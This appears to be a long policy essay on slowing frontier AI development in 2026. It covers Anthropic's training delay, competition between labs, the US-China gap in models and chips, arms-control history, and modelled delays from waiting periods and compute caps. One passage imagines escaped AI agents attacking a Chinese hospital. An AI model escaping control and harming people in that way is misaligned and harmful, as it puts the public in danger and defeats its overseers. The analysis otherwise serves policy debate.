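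*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. This may be its most expensive measure in the short run, because customers can't pay for a model they can't use, and some of them seem to have preferred a competitor's in the third quarter. But a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research once the 14 days are over, so it loses sales but not much speed. If self-improvement decides the race, a pause in releases is a smaller concession than it looks, and outsiders know less about how capable the best systems are.

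Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 engineers to safety work and to make its models harder to steal by replacing other companies' software with its own code, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. One hundred people are about 2 percent of the 5,300 the company employed in September, though this percentage understates the commitment because good engineers are scarce. Preventing theft is also in Anthropic's commercial interest, since a thief could wipe out its lead.

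In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share-sale filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise pace itself unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, the company was delaying a training run on its own. His reading may have been right when he wrote it, and Anthropic may have since changed its mind or found it easier to be cautious with $81 billion of new money. The claim that no company will ever slow down alone is too strong, because companies have done so for weeks at a time, with losses they could easily absorb.

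### Whether competition can reward safety

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes others to copy it. He says the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a particular safety practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

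Some independent evidence suggests that employees care. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they thought it was not living up to its values. The company had a legal reason to disclose this risk and no obvious reason to invent it, but the filing contains about 94 pages of risks, so listing this one does not show that Anthropic considers it likely. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so a threat to leave may persuade them more than a critical newspaper article.

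Events in late 2026 also partly fit Amodei's account. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September, and the White House accord later that month called for something similar from all six companies. A few hours after Amodei announced the training delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on many of the same subjects and said OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

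But OpenAI had already paused training in August, before either of Amodei's essays. Both companies had also experienced similar accidents and faced the same public alarm, so they might have reached similar decisions independently. Showing that one copied the other would require knowing when and why each company made its decision. Amodei's recruitment story is similarly weak evidence, because he reports it from memory and does not say which practices spread.

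Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, because a company in the lead can do more to improve how the others behave but also speeds up the whole field by staying there. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic competes on both safety and capabilities, which leads rivals to copy some of its safety practices but also to try to match its capabilities. He thinks the safety gains are not worth the added competition on capabilities, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Amodei grants that a company in second place can still lead on safety, though with less influence, so the strategy does not require Anthropic to be at the front.

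The disagreement is largely about how difficult the safety problem is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. If careful engineering is enough, then spreading good practices through the industry is valuable and may justify a little extra speed. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, all the companies could adopt Anthropic's practices and still fail, and the extra speed would make them fail sooner. How the companies have competed so far isn't evidence for either view.

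Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry that a candidate who wants to work at Anthropic may mention a safety practice to fit in, and that a rival that hears about it would overestimate how much researchers care. He expects the effects to be good on the whole. In an earlier essay, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he described the company as sometimes making substantial sacrifices for good causes and at other times doing things that deeply disappointed him.

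The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a harsher statement, published on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the policy change of February 2026. The charge of inconsistency is a fair description, given what Anthropic told investors about its business plan. Anthropic would answer that somebody will build such systems anyway and that a careful company should be among the first. Every frontier developer can make the same argument about itself, so the industry can keep accelerating even though it is full of people who are worried.

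The statement may have done some good through the mechanism Amodei describes. Twelve days after it appeared, Anthropic announced the training delay. The company must have made the decision earlier, since the training was due to start in November, and no public evidence links the announcement to the statement. But if criticism encouraged Anthropic to act or to announce what it had done, pressure for safety also works on the company that claims to lead the race to the top.

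### What the companies would have done without rivals

The argument from competition implies that companies would move more slowly if they had no rivals. Nobody can check this directly, because every frontier developer has had strong competitors for as long as AI has sped up AI research.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists driving progress among the benefits of competition, along with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. But a company without rivals would still have reasons to hurry, such as investors to repay and compute contracts to honor. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes AI could do this might see each year of delay as a great loss of life even if nobody else were building AI. Competition may therefore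 explain less of the companies' speed than their leaders suggest when they say they would slow down if others did.

It is also hard to tell whether a company delayed a training run for safety or would have been late anyway. Training runs slip when chips arrive late or experiments disappoint, and a company that expects such a delay has an incentive to call it a safety measure. Anthropic says it chose its delay, and it may well have, but an outsider would need the original schedule to confirm this. Embedded evaluators could see that schedule. Outsiders may also overlook real restraint, because companies may drop or postpone dangerous projects without announcing it.

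Anthropic's next decision on whether to resume training could be more informative than the first six weeks. Amodei has said the company will postpone training further if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If OpenAI resumes and Anthropic keeps waiting, Anthropic will be letting a rival gain an advantage, which neither company clearly did in 2026. If Anthropic resumes on the planned date, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so because its models had become safe enough or because its competitors had come too close.

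## How rival states have behaved, with AI and with earlier weapons

A law could slow every American AI company at once, so that none lost ground to another. But it would not bind companies in China, and the Trump administration has cited the risk of falling behind as a reason not to regulate, according to Rendall and colleagues. The strength of that reason depends on whether China is trying to win an AI race and how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

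### What each government hopes to gain

Many American policymakers see the AI contest as zero-sum, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI first.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese officials spoke of bringing AI into every industry, guiding it by shared human values and helping poorer countries catch up, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Beijing has focused on using AI to improve manufacturing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluded that claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence come almost entirely from people linked to the United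 States.

Neither government's statements are strong evidence. American AI companies benefit from talk of a race because it discourages regulation, and the Chinese government has good reason to sound harmless while it faces American export controls. Chinese companies' actions are stronger evidence. They let anyone download many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to dominate the world through AI. But companies that are behind often give products away to win users, so Chinese companies might stop if they took the lead.

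### The gap in models and chips

The most careful comparison of American and Chinese models comes from CAISI (2026), the American government's center for testing AI. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined, on tasks ranging from hacking to mathematics, and estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind American models.

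The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Companies can tune their models to public tests but not to tests they have never seen. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, so eight months is the more believable figure.

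In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seemed to catch up with American models. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a well-known public ranking and cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of 6 to 12 months might have disappeared. A week later, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a hacking test by the American and British governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

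Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best downloadable models trailed the leading models by four to seven months at hacking, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that this gap has broadly held. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between Chinese and US models at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Both findings can be true because, near the top of a test, a few percentage points can separate models released many months apart.

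Wang estimates the American lead at 6 to 9 months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts it at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu. These estimates compare released models, and the gap between unreleased ones could be wider.

The gap in chips is much larger. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and that the ratio is still rising. Nvidia's H200, which is no longer among its best chips, has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to competing.

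China is far ahead of the United States in electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. But AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that a country needs chips before it needs the power to run them. It also says that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favor China more than an earlier one would. A decade-long slowdown would therefore be riskier for the United States than a year-long one.

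### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a Forethought analysis, argues that the United States can pace AI development without too much risk to its national security because its real advantage is in chips. Parrack puts that advantage at about nine to one. One way to pace development would be for companies to cap the compute they use for research while still selling AI. Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety and considers only its effect on national security.

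The argument is that a lead in research is fragile, so giving up part of it loses less than it seems to, particularly if companies use the time to protect themselves against theft. China could erase a research lead of a few months, but not a lead in data centers, by stealing an American model or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

Having more chips also speeds up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio. American companies could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of their compute, or use twice as much compute as China on research and still extend their lead. They could use the remaining compute for safety, security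 and customers.

Even if China and the United States had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. If five competing American companies each matched China's research compute instead, the ratio would be 13.

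Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down, because OpenAI lost weeks to months to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its accidents in 2026. That may be true of one careless company. But if a steadier pace were reliably faster, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it, and nobody would need to ask whether it would make the country fall behind.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China could combine its companies' compute while American companies kept competing with each other. At Parrack's ratio, four equal Chinese companies would together have slightly more compute than the leading American company, which would lose its speed advantage. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, similarly argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute in a single laboratory. In its assessment,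 China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000.

Parrack replies that an American company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. If five American companies shared all the country's AI compute equally, each would have 1.8 times China's total and would need 28 percent of its chips to match half of China's, which is more than "small" suggests. A company could do that, but a compute cap would have to be high enough to allow it.

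Another objection is that export controls might fail. Parrack says the US lead in compute is multiyear, but it would not last that long without limits on chip sales. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing about 3.3-fold a year and China bought half of the new chips, a nine-to-one lead would shrink to about 1.6 to one after a year. If China bought a fifth of them, the lead would be about five to one. Still, this is a stronger argument against selling China chips than against pacing, since the United States could slow its research without selling China any.

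The last objection is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. Parrack's figures suggest guarding against this by setting American research spending at a multiple of China's. But American officials would have to know what China was spending and how good its unreleased models were. A three-month delay would cut an eight-month lead to five months, but it would put China ahead if the lead were only two months. The United States would still have its chips and could speed up again, so it could recover from the mistake early in a takeoff, though perhaps not during an intelligence explosion.

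Recent history also casts some doubt on the argument. If American research were 1.9 times as fast, the gap would widen by nearly six months every year. But CAISI finds a fairly steady lead of about eight months, and AISI finds that the gap in hacking narrowed after 2025. Perhaps compute matters less than Parrack thinks, or has only begun to matter as AI takes over research.

Chinese companies may also be getting much of their progress from American ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less worth stealing. Wang also credits distillation with keeping China close. If copying is the main reason the gap has stayed steady, the case that the United States could slow down without losing too much ground is stronger than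 Parrack's compute figures alone make it. But China could still catch up by copying, though not pull ahead, so the United States might give up its lead without falling far behind.

### Chips for sale

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Trump administration has since loosened the rules and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there under certain conditions. In the spring of 2026, however, a House committee advanced several bills to tighten controls, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that chips stay where the government has authorized them to be. The American Action Forum lists it among four bills meant to protect America's lead.

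People disagree about whether export controls work. Chatham House expects that controls alone will not slow Chinese AI, partly because smugglers get around them. According to testimony published by the Hudson Institute, controls have helped put China's best chips further behind. Both could be right, since Chinese developers can make good models with worse chips. Brookings says that Zhipu's GLM-5, a Chinese model, matches American coding tools and relies entirely on Chinese chips. Brookings also suggests that controls make less sense if superintelligence is not close, but that assumption looks less safe now that AI is speeding up AI research.

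Wang reports that Beijing also restricts this trade, limiting purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. If the two governments expected AI to decide their survival within two years, Washington probably wouldn't sell chips to China, and Beijing probably wouldn't turn them down. Each government seems to be planning for a long commercial contest. This makes agreement easier in one way, because neither is acting as if it were about to win or lose everything, but it also means that neither feels much urgency about a takeoff.

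### What the two governments have agreed

In autumn 2026, the United States and China held two rounds of talks that touched on AI. The Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* gives the results of the September talks. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* and a Voice of America report cover the November meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

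| Subject | Who said what |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | The United States announced both after the September summit |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said in November that he and Xi agreed some were needed, but gave no details |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the November talks |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed on this, but no written statement released after the talks mentions it |

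As far as is publicly known, the two governments have signed nothing that limits how fast either may develop AI. Trump's September accord was with American companies. The military promise resembles one from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed, according to the White House's written account of their meeting, that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more decisions but is less well documented.

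The incident channel may be the most useful result. If escaped AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital from American servers, Beijing could easily mistake this for a deliberate American attack. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline for similar reasons in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline didn't limit any weapons, but within two months they had signed their first treaty restricting nuclear tests.

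A treaty on pacing would be harder to reach. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. Anthropic thinks the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it defends its advantage in compute. These views are partly compatible, because a country can bargain with an advantage it is prepared to give up. But Parrack's case appeals to Washington because the United States would stay ahead, so American officials would struggle to make that case at home while offering China equality.

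### The atomic bomb after Germany was out of the race

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. German officials decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb, but the Allies did not know this until November 1944, when an intelligence mission captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

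Work on the American atomic bomb continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff had never tried harder to speed up than after the surrender. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos in December 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit the project on grounds of conscience. He later recalled that when he asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others wanted to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

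The main reason for caution about this case is that the United States was still at war with Japan. The project had lost its original purpose but still had a military one, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The case shows that officials found new reasons to continue a project that cost about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 workers at its peak. It does not show that a race continues when no enemy is left.

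This part of the history applies well to AI. If American intelligence agencies proved that China was not trying to build superintelligence, American companies would still be competing with each other and would still have about as many chips to pay for. The mistake about Germany could also recur in a different form. The Allies had little idea how far German physicists had got. Americans can test a Chinese model on the day of its release, but they cannot test whether Beijing intends to race.

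### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and secretly developed weapons. The Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

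In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

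Cheating was easy to hide because a factory can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons in the same tanks. Without inspections, it was also hard for a country to prove that it was complying. President Richard Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who also defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it and assumed the Americans were cheating too.

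Software is similar, because the same chips can serve customers or train a more capable model. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification has worked when inspectors could tell a weapons project from civilian work and the technology was not part of the wider economy. Biology did not meet the first condition, and AI arguably now fails to meet either one.

A secret AI project would be easier to find than a germ laboratory if it needed hundreds of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. Its staff might also talk, as Pasechnik did, though he did so about 15 years after the cheating began.

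The consequences of cheating are a more worrying difference. Nixon could give up germ weapons without a reliable way to check on the Soviet Union because American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A Soviet violation was dangerous, but it did not threaten to put the Soviet Union in charge of the world. A country could not be as relaxed if it believed that a hidden AI project could give its rival a decisive strategic advantage. An unverified AI treaty would therefore probably be less stable than the germ-weapons ban, even if both sides were equally honest.

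### Treaties that each side could check

Nuclear arms control worked better, largely because negotiators limited activities that each side could see the other doing. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and underwater, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Both then continued testing underground.

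The first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, limited silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could photograph them. They did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, so both countries put several warheads on each of many missiles and added thousands of warheads over the next decade. Later treaties set broader limits as inspectors gained access. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

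Checking also exposed violations. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses prohibited it. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. But countries don't always correct the violations that others detect. The United States concluded that Russia had tested a missile banned by the 1987 treaty, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

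AI developers also use things that inspectors can count, such as large data centers. But limiting these would probably shift competition to whatever the treaty did not count, as limits on launchers shifted it to warheads. In AI, it would mostly shift to software. Two countries could obey a limit on chips while their models improved several-fold on the same chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A limit on hardware could delay a takeoff but would need frequent tightening.

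The treaties also took a long time. Eighteen years passed between the first atomic bomb and the test ban, and 27 before any limit on missiles. The talks that produced the 1972 agreements lasted two and a half years. At the recent rate METR reported, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about eight times during talks that long, so a limit written for the first year's models might be irrelevant by the time the talks ended.

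Informal restraint can begin much sooner than a treaty. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without one. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in September 1961. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb during the pause. The pause is closer to what pacing AI would require than any of the later treaties, and three years would be a long time in AI. But a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, so each country knew that the others had stopped. Neither the United States nor China could yet tell whether the other had stopped its AI training runs.

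### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people give up too quickly on restraint. She wrote that people often stop technologies that are worth a lot of money, though many in her field assumed nobody could. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against a common streptococcus, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have held back nuclear power and genetically modified food. Few scientists have tried to clone people or edit babies' genes, and China imprisoned one who did edit them.

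She also questioned whether AI that might kill everyone is worth much to its builders, which is the reasoning behind the stag hunt.

Her list refutes Vinge's claim that an advantage this compelling makes development certain, which is the strongest version of the argument from competition. It is weaker evidence about how often restraint works, because she was looking for successes. In most of her examples, no rival stood to gain quickly either. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait more than 20 years for the clones to grow up, and a country that built more reactors would get electricity but no control over its neighbors. Regulators also held back many of these technologies before many people used them, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

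But deliberately slowing a takeoff requires less than most of her examples did, because nobody would have to give up AI or stop selling it, and a delay of a few years might be enough. The fastest-moving example on her list is genetic engineering. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

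The whole pause took about seven months, which is fast enough to matter even for AI. It worked without inspectors, among scientists who mostly knew each other and had published their methods. They were competing for discoveries and prizes, and few had investors to repay or a government that feared losing a war.

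## Estimates of what a deliberate slowdown would achieve

The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 could specify exactly which ones to stop. An AI company improves its models in many ways at once, so if a rule stops one kind of work, the company can move its staff and chips to the others. The time gained by a rule to slow AI development therefore depends largely on how much useful work it still allows.

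### Amodei's proposals for law

In November 2026, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks the benefits of AI are too great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But he does want American companies to slow down, and he proposed a law with five main elements, most of which Lifland quotes and discusses:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
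- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could make the wait much longer.
- Regulators would pace the frontier, which for Amodei means blocking models that pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

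According to Mowshowitz, he wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits.

The waiting period slows every company that trains a better model, while assessments, tests and evaluators slow a company only if they find a problem and somebody acts on it.

### How a rule becomes a delay

The AI Futures Project estimates delays with a computer model of takeoff. In the model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which grows much as in Jones's equation. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments, so better AI increases the effort going into further research.

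Each rule acts on a different part of this loop. A waiting period leaves the company using older, weaker AI systems as researchers. A compute cap reduces the compute available for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. A delayed training run only postpones one addition to training compute. The forecasters compare when AI reaches a milestone with and without the rule, across many combinations of uncertain inputs.

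The table gives Lifland's median estimates for waiting periods and the training delay. The estimate for the cap is rough and comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Rule | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
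| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar delays for superintelligence, including 37 days for a 14-day wait. It uses the same model, so it is not independent support. The model also failed to predict how much AI would be speeding up research by late 2026. An error in the speed of takeoff would change all the delays in the table, but probably not their order, because the rules differ so much in how much work they do not affect.

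### Waiting periods

A company that has to wait longer than Anthropic's 14 days still loses only the new model's advantage over the old one. A 60-day wait therefore sets research back 30 days if the new model would double the speed of research, but only 10 days if it would make research 20 percent faster.

These losses add up over successive models, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by 126 days. They also grow when models improve in larger steps. A waiting period therefore slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one, and slows the later, more dangerous stages most. Lifland and colleagues suggest that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept such a rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

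In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström estimates how much time Anthropic would gain from the 14-day wait it has adopted. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. Progress would not actually stop, so 84 days is the most that six waits could gain. Häggström calls the offer inadequate and argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

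Anthropic has not adopted the 60- to 90-day wait on its own, perhaps because it would lose too much time to competitors. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would lose 45 days per generation, so two generations would use up a three-month lead. A 14-day wait would lose only seven days per generation. A company can adopt the short wait alone, but the longer one needs a law or an agreement.

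If the rule covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company might easily evade it by releasing many small updates, none large enough to count. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety research would make the rule less burdensome, but companies could use them to hide other work.

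A company could presumably sell its new model during the wait, and Lifland and colleagues see an advantage in releasing a model to the public before its developer uses it for research. But a Chinese company could immediately use the model in its own research, while the American company that built it had to wait. Regulators could also keep new models off the market during the wait, but that would make the wait much more expensive and leave the public knowing less about what AI can do.

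Longer waits would gain more. Lifland and colleagues tentatively suggest nine months. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests six months as a stopgap, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Models now improve a great deal in nine months, so a company that had to wait that long would be doing its research with far weaker AI than it could build.

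### Caps on research compute

A compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that can go to improving AI capabilities. Nobody can enforce one without knowing how companies use their chips, so Larsen and Dean begin with disclosure. Their proposal has four steps:

1. The company logs every job its chips run, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. A mixture of AI and human reviewers does the sorting.
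3. It publishes the shares, and an independent auditor checks them.
4. It moves compute out of capabilities research until the share is below the cap.

In one example, a company starts by using 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for other research, such as safety. It then cuts the share for capabilities research to 19 percent and raises the shares for customers to 51 percent and other research to 11 percent.

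The cap costs a company less than turning chips off, because it can earn money from the chips it moves out of research. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift compute from research to serving customers. But a company that did this alone would soon fall behind. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, as one estimate of the American advantage over China assumes, a company that cut research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute would do research about half as fast as a rival that made no cut. Audited disclosure wouldn't remove this penalty, but it would let several companies cut together and check that the others had done so.

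A cap on the share of compute used for research also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, then after about 15 months, 15 percent of it would equal 64 percent of the original total. Westover's version avoids this by limiting research to a percentage of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026.

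The simplest way to cheat is to hide chips or misreport how they are used. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is fairly optimistic that inspectors can check the amount and allocation of compute now or soon, partly because so few companies have enough of it. Checking the purpose of research is harder, because a company can call an experiment safety research even though it also makes models more capable, or train a new model on the answers it has sold to customers. Larsen and Dean count the compute used to generate those answers separately for this reason, and admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely.

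Lifland and colleagues propose a way around the problem of definition. A company would spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work. If it used the 25 percent to improve capabilities, it would fund the work alone and share the benefits with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting at 5 percent and raising the minimum if the arrangement works.

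American companies could accept a cap more easily than Chinese ones because they have much more compute. A rival country could still use the slowdown to develop better algorithms, and nobody could detect that by counting American chips.

### Why a delayed training run gains so little

Amodei compared Anthropic's six-week delay with the few months separating the leading American companies, whereas Lifland's estimate of two or three days is for how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if all other research continued.

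Research continues during the delay, so the later training run uses what researchers have learned in the meantime. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, six weeks of progress makes the later run about 16 percent more efficient. The company permanently loses only the help the new AI would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If that help would have made research 5 to 7 percent faster, the loss is two to three days, which matches the model's result. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

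*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* says that final training runs use only about 10 percent of research compute, and argues for limiting the other 90 percent too. A halt to training also creates what the essay calls an overhang. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, so companies can make a larger jump when it ends. Progress is then faster for a while, perhaps just as AI reaches the abilities that people most wanted time to study.

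A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that Amodei had announced the delay so publicly that an employee would probably expose a pretense. A rival country would gain almost nothing from a single delay like this, for the same reason that the delay does so little to slow AI.

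Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limiting the results of training instead of its timing. Developers would agree not to go below certain scores for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but is easier to cheat than a compute cap. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. The limit also would not cover improvements that developers make after the initial training.

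### When compute sets the pace

The AI Futures model gives AI researchers a large role. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, November 2025) assumes that better algorithms come only from experiments, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion through software alone.

They start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. The length of task that AI could complete was growing exponentially, and so was compute. In their model, the length of task depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, then:

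growth rate of task length = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of task length. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The relationship was close to what they expected, but two families are not much evidence, and the gains from extra compute seemed to level off somewhat in the largest models.

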